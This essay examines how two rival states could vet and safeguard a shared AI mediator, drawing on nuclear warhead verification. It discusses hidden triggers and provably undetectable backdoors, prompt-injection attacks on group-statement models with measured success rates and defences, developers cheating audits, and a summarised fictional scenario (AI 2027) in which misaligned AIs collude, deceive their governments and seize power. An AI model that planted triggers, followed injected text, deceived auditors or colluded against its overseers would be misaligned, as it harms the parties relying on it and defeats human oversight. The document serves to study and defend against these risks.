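Treaties have already used simpler radiation checks. Inspectors under a 1987 US–Soviet treaty could tell two types of missile apart by their neutrons. MacArthur (2014) notes in *Warhead Confirmation* that measurements under the later New START treaty confirmed that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. Confirming that a hidden object is a warhead is harder.

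*Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* describes how American experts showed a Russian delegation an information barrier in August 2001, using a classified plutonium item. Thirteen years later, MacArthur still called the American demonstration on a weapon component the only measurement of its kind.

In June 2009 a Russian weapons laboratory showed American observers its own device, AVNG, which the two countries had planned together. The device checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was below 0.1 (*Testing the AVNG*). The observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, and each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's measurements. To check that the video was real, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects, such as an airline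 baggage tag, and looked for them on the screen. They also telephoned to ask the operators to wave at the camera, and chose which plutonium sample to measure next.

AVNG had an open mode, which displayed the full readings for unclassified samples, and a secure mode, which showed only the lamps. The computer that took the measurements received no signal telling it which mode was on, so it could not easily be programmed to work correctly only during a test. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues concluded in *AVNG Authentication Features* that each such measure adds confidence, but that the confidence is generally not absolute.

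The project also showed how slow joint design can be. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, reports that the experts met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly calls, but needed more contact. The work took so long that many of them left before it ended. Luke concludes that adversaries can design a measurement system together if they keep the problem narrow and are prepared to work hard.

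### The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first in this field between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They agreed on a design, and each built a prototype. An inspector could ask the host to replace any module, then take the original away to examine.

The first field test came in June 2009. Norway played a nuclear-armed country called Torland and Britain played the inspectors, so each saw the problem from the other's position. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Both prototypes worked, but *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), by the two governments, acknowledges that the inspectors used the host's equipment without authenticating it during the exercise.

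By 2014 Norway and the United Kingdom had tested the device on real plutonium, and in the laboratory it could confirm that a sample was weapons-grade. They wrote two versions of its software in different programming languages to see which was easier to check. However, their report *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

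A 2010 exercise in Britain showed that a sound device is not enough if the inspectors know too little about the place where it operates. The organisers had told the host to put security first, so it withheld the building plans and would not explain how the containers were made. The inspectors could not tell whether the host could fool the detector, and they left unsure how the operations they had seen fitted into dismantling a weapon.

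The project also distinguished trust, an expectation about another party's motives, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Two states that trust each other very little may still be confident that they would notice cheating. Joint vetting of a mediator would have to produce the same kind of confidence.

### Choosing one machine at random

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way around the argument over who examines the device last:

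1. Both sides design the device together and ban "black boxes", meaning any part that one of them does not fully understand.
2. The host checks several identical copies for leaks.
3. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home.
4. At home they examine their copy in private, and can take it apart.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for the inspection, then use it.

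The inspectors never open the copy that examines the warhead, but they take others home to check, so a host that tampers with some of the copies risks getting caught. Suppose it puts a secret switch in five out of ten. The chance that the inspectors use a doctored copy and take home a clean one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If they take home three copies, the chance that they use a doctored one and all three are clean falls to about 6%. This assumes that they would recognise the switch if they examined a doctored copy. Each side must also guard the copies throughout, which MacArthur and colleagues warn can become cumbersome and expensive.

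### Going back to a chip from the 1970s

A hidden switch is hard to recognise in a modern processor, which has billions of transistors. Kütt and Glaser (2019) wrote in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that almost thirty years of research had not produced a widely accepted information barrier, and blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. They built one around the Apple IIe home computer's processor, the 6502, which has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs. A designer in the 1970s is also unlikely to have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet imagined.

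The device compares an item's radiation with a template, a recording from an item that both sides accept as genuine. It sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy bands and calculates

χ² = the sum, over all 12 bands, of (M − T)²/T

where M is the count for the item and T is the count in the template. If the template has 1,000 counts in one band and the item has 1,100, that band adds 100²/1,000 = 10. A total above an agreed threshold turns the lamp red. Kütt and Glaser measured a valid and an invalid item 150 times each, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. Each measurement took two or three minutes.

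The prototype's tests used weak laboratory sources, not a warhead. Real inspectors would need a trustworthy template, which the device would have to store without revealing, and a way to confirm that the chip matched the old design. The prototype is therefore evidence that very simple electronics can do the job, but not that two governments would accept the result.

### Where the comparison fails

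Two states can compare their copies of the mediator to confirm that the weights are identical. They can't establish from this how the mediator will behave, because nobody can trace what each part of a language model does the way an expert can with a 6502 processor.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about AI in general. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept.

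The inspectors of AVNG also had plutonium samples of known mass and composition, so they knew what result the machine should give. Testers of a mediator have no equivalent for a question like the right timetable for a withdrawal, which no laboratory can certify. They can establish whether the mediator leaked a number or broke a stated rule, but the two states have to agree on what fairness means before testers can check for it.

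According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baker argued in 2023 that the difficulties of checking AI might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on things they can verify, such as chips. This would help with a treaty that limits how much computing power each country uses, but less with a mediator, because a biased model can run on chips that pass inspection.

A model is easier to vet than a warhead detector in two respects. Software can be copied exactly, so each state can examine at home the same model that will run in the talks, without having to choose among copies at random. Secrecy may also be less of an obstacle. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms-control treaties often fail because the inspections needed to prove compliance would also expose military secrets. A mediator built on a published model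 contains neither state's secrets until the talks begin. If it used a company's confidential model, inspecting it would expose the company's secrets.

As with the old chip, the states could also choose a model whose developer published it before their dispute began. That would make a bias planted for this dispute unlikely, but the developer could still have planted a trigger years earlier for general use.

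### What joint vetting of a model could include

The states could start with the training records. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that leading developers keep signed records of each saved version of a model, with its data sources, training settings and test results. The two states could then repeat a randomly chosen part of the training and compare the outcome with the record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses re-running work in this way, but assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat such checks, and it is unclear whether this one would withstand that effort. Even accurate records may not reveal a problem with the model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model behave in ways its developers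 did not intend.

Open weights would let each state run the model on its own computers and test it as often as it liked. A state could feed in disputes and study the answers (which *AI Integrity* calls black-box evaluation) or examine the numbers inside the model as it works (white-box evaluation). Fully examining the largest models would be very expensive, and the same access would let a state practise attacks.

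Each state should write some of its tests in secret, because a developer that knows the questions can prepare the model for them. If the developer also runs the model, it can cheat more directly by correcting a few answers during the test. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes hiding the real test among many other questions. For example, a developer that can alter only 100 answers could change half of a 200-question test if it knew which questions counted, but only about ten on average if they were hidden in a set of 2,000.

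The states would then have to combine their findings without a referee. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers auditors from different jurisdictions who keep their questions private, some of whom may secretly be helping the company they audit. Using the median of their results can limit the damage. If three honest auditors measure a bias of 8, 9 and 9 points and two dishonest ones report zero, the average is 5.2 but the median is 8. The method needs an honest majority. With only two auditors, one reporting 8 and the other zero, the median is 4 and nobody can tell who is lying. Two rival states would do better to reveal their questions after the test, so that each can repeat the other's work.

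Joint trials would correspond to AVNG's open mode. Negotiators from both states would act out invented disputes, and afterwards everyone would see all the private submissions and check what the mediator had done with them. The trials should look as much like the real talks as possible. Unlike the AVNG computer, a language model has to see the contents to do its work, so it might recognise an invented dispute from its wording.

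Once both states approve a version, they would freeze it and record its hash, so that attestation could later confirm that the machine is running that version. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to test a model whose developer refuses to publish the weights. The tests run inside secure hardware, which keeps the weights and the questions confidential and ties the results to one exact model.

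Both states would have to approve the system again after any update. They could rerun their old tests automatically, but they would also need new secret ones, because the developer may have seen the earlier questions. They would also need a rule for disagreements, since a state that wanted to stall could object to every update. For example, they could keep using the old version until both approve the new one, and let either state suspend the talks if someone finds a serious flaw in the old version.

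### Swapping the names

In one of the simplest and most useful tests each state could run, testers give the mediator a dispute, record its proposal, then swap the two parties' names and run the dispute again. If the names don't influence the mediator, the proposal should not change.

For example, the testers could take 200 invented border disputes in which one state has troops in a district and another wants them out. They run each dispute twice, once with State A's troops in the district and once with State B's, and score each proposal from 0 to 100 by how favorable it is to the state with the troops. For each dispute, they then subtract State B's score from State A's. A positive difference means that the mediator gave A better terms than it gave B in the same position.

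Suppose the average difference is 2 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error, which measures how far the average might be off by chance, is

10/√200 ≈ 0.7

The average gap is almost three times its standard error. If the mediator had no bias, a gap at least this large would appear only about once in 200 such experiments, so the testers should conclude that the bias is real. Its true size is probably between 0.6 and 3.4 points.

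A real bias can still be small. The border dispute has a four-month range of possible timetables, and 2% of that is about two and a half days. The states might accept this, or they might refuse on principle to use a machine that favours one of them. They should agree on the largest bias they would accept before they see the result, since the state that benefits will otherwise call any bias trivial. To detect a shift of half a percentage point as reliably as one of two points, the testers would need 16 times as many disputes, or 3,200.

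An average can also hide biases that cancel out. A mediator that favoured A by 6 points on territory and B by 6 points on trade would score zero on an even mixture of the two, so the testers should report each kind of dispute separately. The test also detects only bias that depends on the states' names. Swapping the names will not reveal a bias towards whichever state already holds the land, even though that bias would always help State A in the real dispute.

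One remedy is for an ordinary program to replace the names with "Party 1" and "Party 2" before the text reaches the model. The model could still infer which party is which from place names, the history of the dispute or the style of each submission, so the testers would need to repeat the experiment with these details swapped too.

### Why testing may miss a hidden trigger

The name-swap test works because an ordinary bias affects many disputes a little. A hidden trigger leaves nearly all of them untouched. Suppose one input in a million activates the trigger, and the states try 10,000 inputs at random. The chance that they find it is

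1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

If a hidden trigger appeared in one in a million random tests, testers would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of finding it. A trigger could be much rarer than that. If it is a particular sequence of eight words, each from a list of 1,000, it is one of 10²⁴ possible sequences, and no practical amount of random testing would be likely to find it. The state that planted it could put those words into its submission whenever it wanted the mediator's help.

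Besides trying random inputs, testers can look for suspicious patterns inside the model or concentrate on phrases that a rival might plausibly use. But an attacker can design a trigger to evade known detection methods, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that planted behaviour can, in theory, be undetectable. A state should therefore not conclude that a rival's model is free of triggers, however many tests it passes.

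A state could instead limit what a trigger could do, for example by allowing the mediator only a few answers. The states could also run two models from unconnected developers and investigate whenever the models' proposals differ sharply. A trigger in one model would be unlikely to work in the other, though both may share ordinary biases from similar training data.

### Building the model together

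If neither state can fully check the other's model, the two might try to build one together. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American and a leading Chinese AI company into a laboratory funded by both governments. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt a version of it to each country's values. Each country would get roughly half of the computing power for running the models.

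The joint laboratory's main purpose is to end the race for more powerful AI, not to supply a mediator. Goldstein and Salib argue that a promise between two countries to share their best models would not be enough, because either might secretly develop a better one and hand over an inferior version. If the joint laboratory always had the best model in the world, neither country would need to fear falling behind.

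The plan is attractive for mediation because both countries' engineers would have watched the training from the start. But the mediator would have to be a third version that both countries approved, because neither would want to use the one adapted to the other's values. Working in the same laboratory would also give each side opportunities to plant something. And the original credibility problem would remain, since either government could keep its best researchers and ideas at home and let the joint laboratory fall behind.

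The AVNG project is a discouraging precedent for anything so large. American and Russian experts needed years to agree on a detector that performed three checks on plutonium. A frontier AI laboratory would have a much broader task, and its staff would share technology that both governments consider vital to their military power.

Rivals might find it easier to cooperate on methods of checking AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared four areas of research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asking whether cooperation in each might speed up dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They judged two areas less risky: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols such as safety standards and definitions of an AI incident. They thought cooperation on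 shared infrastructure and joint evaluations looked harder but did not rule it out.

These are the researchers' judgements rather than trial results, but there are precedents. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries.

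A participant in joint work on verification could hide a flaw in the checking tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would suit the name-swap test and the software for running secret tests, because neither contains anything a government needs to hide.

Evaluations of a mediator may also be safer to share than the ones that worry Bucknall and colleagues most, such as tests of whether a model can help design a biological weapon, which may reveal dangerous knowledge. Testing whether a mediator treats two imaginary states equally reveals very little. As a sensible first project, two rivals might therefore each write some of a few hundred invented disputes and use them to test a published model that belongs to neither side.

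## How a shared mediator could be manipulated or captured

Even after two rivals have tested a model together, approved it and locked it in a guarded room, people will still have reasons to manipulate it once the real talks begin. The parties can feed it misleading text, and the people who run it can change what it does. The model may also favour one party without anyone having planned it. A supposedly neutral mediator is captured when one party or the model's supplier, host or own aims control it.

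### Parties that play the system

A party can misstate its limits to any mediator, and systems that write common-ground statements can be misled in similar ways. Tessler and colleagues warn that people who use the Habermas Machine repeatedly may learn to manipulate it even if they don't understand how it works. They call for research into such strategies and for red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points.

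A faction could try to manipulate a mediator by objecting fiercely to a draft it was happy with. The Habermas Machine's results suggest this might work, because its revised statements gave minority opinions more weight after the critiques. Nobody seems to have tested how much a faction would gain. One remedy would be to have each side mark the drafts it would sign, and only then write critiques. A side that marked too few would risk ending up with no agreement.

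Organised participants can also rank statements insincerely. Suppose nine residents of the border district use the Schulze method to decide how long State A's inspectors should keep visiting. Four want permanent visits, with five years as their second choice and none as their third. Three want five years, then permanent visits, then none. Two want none, then five years, then permanent visits. The first group could pretend to like the five-year option least:

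| Contest | Honest rankings | First group ranks five years last |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent against five years | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Five years against none | 7–2 | 3–6 |
| Permanent against none | 7–2 | 7–2 |
| Winner | Five years | Permanent |

The false rankings create a cycle, and the Schulze method resolves it in favour of permanent visits. The trick can backfire if the three residents who want five years respond by ranking permanent visits last. "None" then beats both other options, although seven of the nine like it least.

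Keeping the rankings secret until everyone has voted makes this harder, because the first group has to know roughly how the others will vote. An organised faction may already know that from polls. Tessler and colleagues note that a rule based on how strongly people feel may be even easier to exploit, since people can exaggerate their feelings.

### Text written for the model

A participant can also manipulate the mediator through prompt injection, by submitting text that looks like ordinary content but that the model treats as an instruction. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Zambrano and colleagues, 2026) reports that academics have hidden such text in their papers to influence reviews written by AI.

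The researchers tested the same weakness in group statements. They took real opinions on 62 policy questions from the Habermas Machine experiments and replaced one participant's opinion with an attack. Seven small language models then wrote group statements with and without the attack. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model had reported the majority view correctly before the attack, which left 35,521 pairs of statements.

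A single attack often changed the group's apparent position. An attack in favour of the proposal turned a statement that took no clear side into a supporting one 79% of the time, and reversed an opposing statement 58% of the time. Attacks against a proposal were less effective, at 49% and 35%. Orders addressed to the model and demands that it declare agreement impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. The attacks apparently worked mainly because the models could not distinguish a participant's opinion from their operator's instructions.

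These figures probably overstate the danger to a well-designed mediator. Each attack also removed a real opinion, and that alone could tip an evenly divided group. The models were small, and they wrote one statement directly, without the Habermas Machine's simulated election or a vote by the members. But the attacks worked best on closely divided groups, which most need a mediator.

Gudiño and colleagues then added defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time:

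| Defences in place | Statements with the wrong position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that deletes suspicious text | 47.7% |
| The detector, plus a short summary of each opinion in a fixed format | 41.6% |
| Both of these, plus training to count the positions before writing | 20.2% |

The detector caught more than 99% of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, yet nearly half of the statements were still wrong. Much of the remaining error therefore probably came from a weak model miscounting the opinions that were left. The full set of defences also changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack.

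A determined state would be harder to defend against than these prepared texts. It could practise against any detector it had a copy of, and it could hide an attack in thousands of pages of maps and old agreements. The parties could reduce the risk by having a separate program summarise each submission in a short form before the mediator reads it, and by letting each state check the form for its own side. The forms would leave out some nuance, and the program that fills them in could itself be attacked.

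### Leanings towards particular countries

A mediator can favour one party even if nobody tampers with it. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models from American, French and Chinese developers for this kind of bias. They were from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and the data company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Swapping countries within these scenarios produced 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible courses of action.

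The models often recommended less escalation and less intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are more useful for deciding how to test a mediator than for choosing one.

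It is also unclear whom this leaning would help. A mediator that expected Washington to escalate might press Beijing for larger concessions, or it might try harder to restrain Washington. Jensen and colleagues measured advice to a single government and deliberately set no correct answer.

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, criticise the CSIS design for using fictional scenarios and having no unbiased reference point. They instead used 722 United Nations Security Council records to test four models on the council's five permanent members. In one test, a model had to vote as a particular country on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. The country's score rose by 1 when the model voted for a draft the country had voted against, and fell by 1 for the opposite mistake. Mistakes involving abstentions counted for half.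 A total above zero meant that the model made the country look more supportive of the drafts than it had been.

In another test, the researchers took resolutions that had passed, told the models that a veto had blocked them, and asked which country had probably cast it. In the other three tests, they asked which of two countries was less cooperative, had the models rank all five countries by their contributions, and compared the slant of headlines. Overall, the models portrayed China and Russia as more obstructive than the reference points implied, and the United Kingdom, the United States and France as more supportive.

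The veto test shows how hard it is to define bias here. The models mostly named Russia as the country that had vetoed the resolutions. Choi and colleagues count this as bias because none of the five permanent members had vetoed them. But a model might name Russia based solely on how often each country had used its veto in the past.

Choi and colleagues prefer to judge a model by how accurately it describes each country, even if that means describing countries differently. The name-swap test in the previous section uses the other common standard, under which the names should make no difference. Rival states would have to choose between these standards. If State A has broken two earlier agreements, a mediator that aims for accuracy may propose stricter inspections for A, while one that ignores names and history will not. State A would call the first mediator biased, and State B would call the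 second naive. The states could settle this beforehand by agreeing on a list of past events that the mediator may take into account.

### Steering a settlement without a false statement

A mediator that never lies can still decide much of the outcome through the order of its proposals. In the border dispute, both states would accept anything from eight to twelve months. Suppose the mediator suggests one timetable at a time and stops at the first that both accept. If it starts at three months and works upwards, they settle on eight, the best result for B, while if it starts at twenty-four and works downwards, they settle on twelve, the best for A. Real delegations might reject the first acceptable timetable and hold out for something better.

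Choice of words can have a similar effect. Calling the district "occupied" in a preamble supports B's case, while "disputed" supports A's. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, found that language models introduce slants of this kind when they edit other people's writing. They gave nine models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to turn them into social media posts or improve them while keeping the author's meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

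The models still shifted the texts, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The shifts correlated only moderately (0.41) with the models' stated opinions. When asked directly, the models expressed a favourable view of atheism, yet they made other people's posts less favourable to it. The parties would therefore have to give a mediator texts to edit and compare the versions, since asking for its opinions would tell them little about how it edits.

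Small shifts can accumulate when people keep reading each other's edited words. Tsirtsis and colleagues model a network in which everyone repeatedly averages their original opinion with the edited opinions of others. Let λ be the weight that people put on their original opinion. Let m be the share of each opinion that survives the editing, while the rest moves towards the AI's own neutral point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, then:

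long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

If m is 0.9 and people are easily influenced (λ = 0.1), the final shift is about 4.7 times the one-off bias. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the shift reached 8.9 times the bias. If λ is 0.8, as it might be for government delegations with fixed instructions, the final shift is only about a quarter of the one-off bias. By this model, a biased mediator is more dangerous in a long public consultation than in talks between two stubborn negotiating teams.

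Tsirtsis and colleagues measured what the AI wrote but simulated the people. They cite other experiments in which AI changed people's political views by supplying facts and evidence for one side, and others in which a writing assistant shifted the opinions people expressed without their noticing. Negotiators may also become less watchful over time. Mathen and Sharma warn that negotiators could come to treat an AI's recommendations as authoritative and let it set the order and framing of the talks.

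The parties can remove some of this influence with simple rules. The mediator could present several packages at once, in random order, and each state could have its own AI check every draft for loaded words. The mediator's choice of which packages to present is a harder problem, because neither state can easily judge a proposal it never sees.

### Developers, hosts and whoever writes the instructions

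A single line in a model's instructions can bias its answers. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. X had published the feature's instructions, so the researchers could run the same setup on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's explanations contained 1,170 factual claims, which another AI model sorted by the side they supported.

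When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of the claims backed it and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion rights, most of the claims backed it and 4% opposed it. The researchers then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. The slant came mainly from the guideline to provide truthful insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant.

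That guideline is general style advice, so two governments could read a similar line in a mediator's instructions and see nothing wrong. To detect any bias, they would have to repeat the researchers' test, deleting one line at a time and checking whether the proposals moved towards either side. Publishing the instructions makes this test possible, but the governments would still need attestation to confirm that the machine is using the published version.

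Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act are unlikely to prevent this kind of slant, because it probably falls outside their definitions of serious risk. Companies that share a mediator could write penalties into their contract with the supplier, but two states would find it harder to punish a supplier in a third country.

A developer can also gain power over the parties because they depend on it. Mathen and Sharma note that AI systems in conflict zones need constant updating, which takes money and skilled staff. Freezing the approved version prevents unwanted changes, but a treaty may last for decades, and if only one company can repair the system, it can demand new terms when something breaks. Its government can press it to do so. The state that hosts the machine can also cut the electricity when the talks go badly for it. Both risks would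 be smaller if each party held a complete copy of the system and had the right to run it elsewhere with the other's inspectors present.

### Many mediators built on one model

Human mediators make different mistakes from one another, so a bad one affects only the disputes he or she handles. A widely used AI model would bring the same bias to every dispute. If it tended to favour longer submissions, for instance, it would tend to favour the richer party, which can pay for more drafting. A supplier that wanted to help one side could also do so wherever the model was used, with a single update.

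Using several models helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three models wrongly favours State A in 10% of disputes. If the errors are independent, all three will make this mistake in one dispute in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the errors have the same cause, such as similar training data, all three will still be wrong in one dispute in ten, and their agreement will make the wrong answer seem more reliable.

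The evidence suggests that leading models share many biases. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases in models from five different families, and suggest that overlapping training data from the internet may be the reason. Choi and colleagues tested four models, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the overall pattern was still unfavourable to China. A government therefore cannot assume that a model from its own country will favour it, or that the biases of models from two rival countries will cancel out. The parties could measure the overlap before they choose by running candidate models on the same invented disputes and counting how often they err in the same direction.

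### A mediator with aims of its own

The most extreme kind of capture would come from the AI itself. AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a treaty system called Consensus-1 in the darker of its two endings. In that ending, the United States and China each come to rely on an AI far more intelligent than any human. Neither AI has the goals its developers intended, and the two secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each also convinces its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons.

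In 2029 the two AIs propose to end the arms race they have encouraged by having both countries replace them with a single successor, programmed to want America and China to flourish. The two AIs design this successor, Consensus-1, and its hardware together, and international monitors watch the replacement. But Consensus-1 is really a compromise between the two AIs, and it inherits their goals. It waits until it has enough power, then kills almost everyone in 2030.

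The scenario is a story about the future, so it cannot show how likely such an outcome is. Its writers compare their guesses about these AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They also think a jointly designed treaty AI could work. They consider it impossible today but easy once people know how to make very intelligent systems reliably pursue the goals they are given. Each country would then have to check that the other was replacing its old systems. A country that broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as its rival.

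In the scenario, the checks fail because each government relies on its own AI to examine the shared design, and the two AIs collude while appearing to agree independently. Collusion would also defeat Shulman's proposal for cross-examination, in which the weaker side's AI questions the stronger side's. The warnings in the story come from weaker AI models, which flag some of the lies, and from worried human researchers, whose memos the company's leaders ignore.

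Rivals could make collusion harder by using weaker, separately trained models as examiners, preventing them from communicating privately, and agreeing beforehand on what evidence would lead them to stop the project. They could also keep the mediator's job small. Consensus-1 is dangerous because it runs both countries' most important systems. A model that proposes a withdrawal timetable from an isolated machine could still give bad advice, but it would have far fewer ways to act on aims of its own.

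### When the mediator helps the wrong people

A mediator can serve its parties faithfully and still harm others. Forethought concedes that cartels and coup plotters could also use one. Like honest negotiators, the members of these groups have secrets and fear that the others will cheat.

Suppose three construction firms could build a road for $6 million, $7 million and $8 million. In competitive bidding, the cheapest firm might win with a price just under $7 million. A confidential mediator could learn all three costs, tell the other two firms to bid high, and let the cheapest win at $10 million. The firms could share the extra $3 million without showing one another their accounts, and if the mediator then deleted the session, it would also delete the evidence of collusion.

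Forethought expects the benefits of such tools to outweigh the harm, partly because they would also help the rest of society organise against cartels and plotters. This may be right, but the road authority in the example would first have to discover that it had been cheated. A law could require commercial operators to keep an encrypted record that only a court can open. Honest companies might accept this, but rival governments probably would not, because the record could be stolen. The law also would not stop a group that ran an open model on its own computers.

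Peace talks can harm outsiders too. The two governments in the border dispute might find a deal that suits them both but leaves the district's residents without compensation for lost homes. The residents took no part in vetting the mediator and may never learn which other deals it considered.

### What each remedy leaves standing

Some protections apply to any shared mediator, whatever the particular threat. The table compares five of them.

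| Remedy | Helps most against | Leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Several models that must agree | A flaw or hidden trigger in one model | Shared bias, collusion between models, false submissions |
| Published instructions | A slanted prompt | Bias in the model itself, false submissions |
| Ratification by people | Terms that are visibly bad | Leaks, slow persuasion, better deals that nobody proposed |
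| Appeal | A mistake that a party can identify | Slants that nobody notices, use of appeals to cause delay |
| The right to leave | Terms worse than having no deal | Leaks, an unfair share of the gains |

When several models mediate together, their resistance to manipulation depends heavily on how they reach agreement. In its review of earlier research, *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) notes that strategic participants can strongly affect a group's decisions, and that the group's resistance depends on how it combines opinions and who can talk to whom. It cites Amayuelas and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that an attacker could use a language model to write arguments that derailed a debate among other models. The states should therefore have each model write its proposal without seeing the others' answers. If all the models must agree, a captured model cannot impose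 a deal, but a state that wants the talks to fail could use it to block one.

Governments are more likely to insist on ratification by people than on any other protection. It works well for a text they can read in full, but less well when they have relied on the mediator for months to explain what the text means. In AI 2027, human leaders approve and celebrate Consensus-1. For an independent reading, each government could give the final text to advisers who took no part in the talks and did not use the mediator.

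Zaghouani's proposal to let participants trace and challenge clauses would give them a form of appeal. Mathen and Sharma warn that AI systems without any means of appeal or correction may repeat old harms faster and less visibly. But if another copy of the same model hears the appeal, it will probably repeat the mediator's mistake. A human panel may need to see both sides' secrets to judge whether a proposal was fair, and the parties may have chosen a machine because they could not agree on a person to trust with those secrets. The panel could start with what it can check without them, such as whether the mediator followed its published instructions.

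All five remedies protect the parties. A cartel could adopt every one of them, so people outside the talks would still depend on courts, regulators and journalists for protection.

The right to leave limits how much a captured mediator can take. Even a mediator that secretly works for A cannot get A thirteen months if B remembers its limit of twelve and is willing to walk out. But it can push B to twelve and give A the entire gain from the deal. It might also persuade B that failed talks would be worse than B had thought, and so get B to raise its limit. B should therefore write down its limit before the talks begin and revise it only on the advice of people who do not use the mediator.
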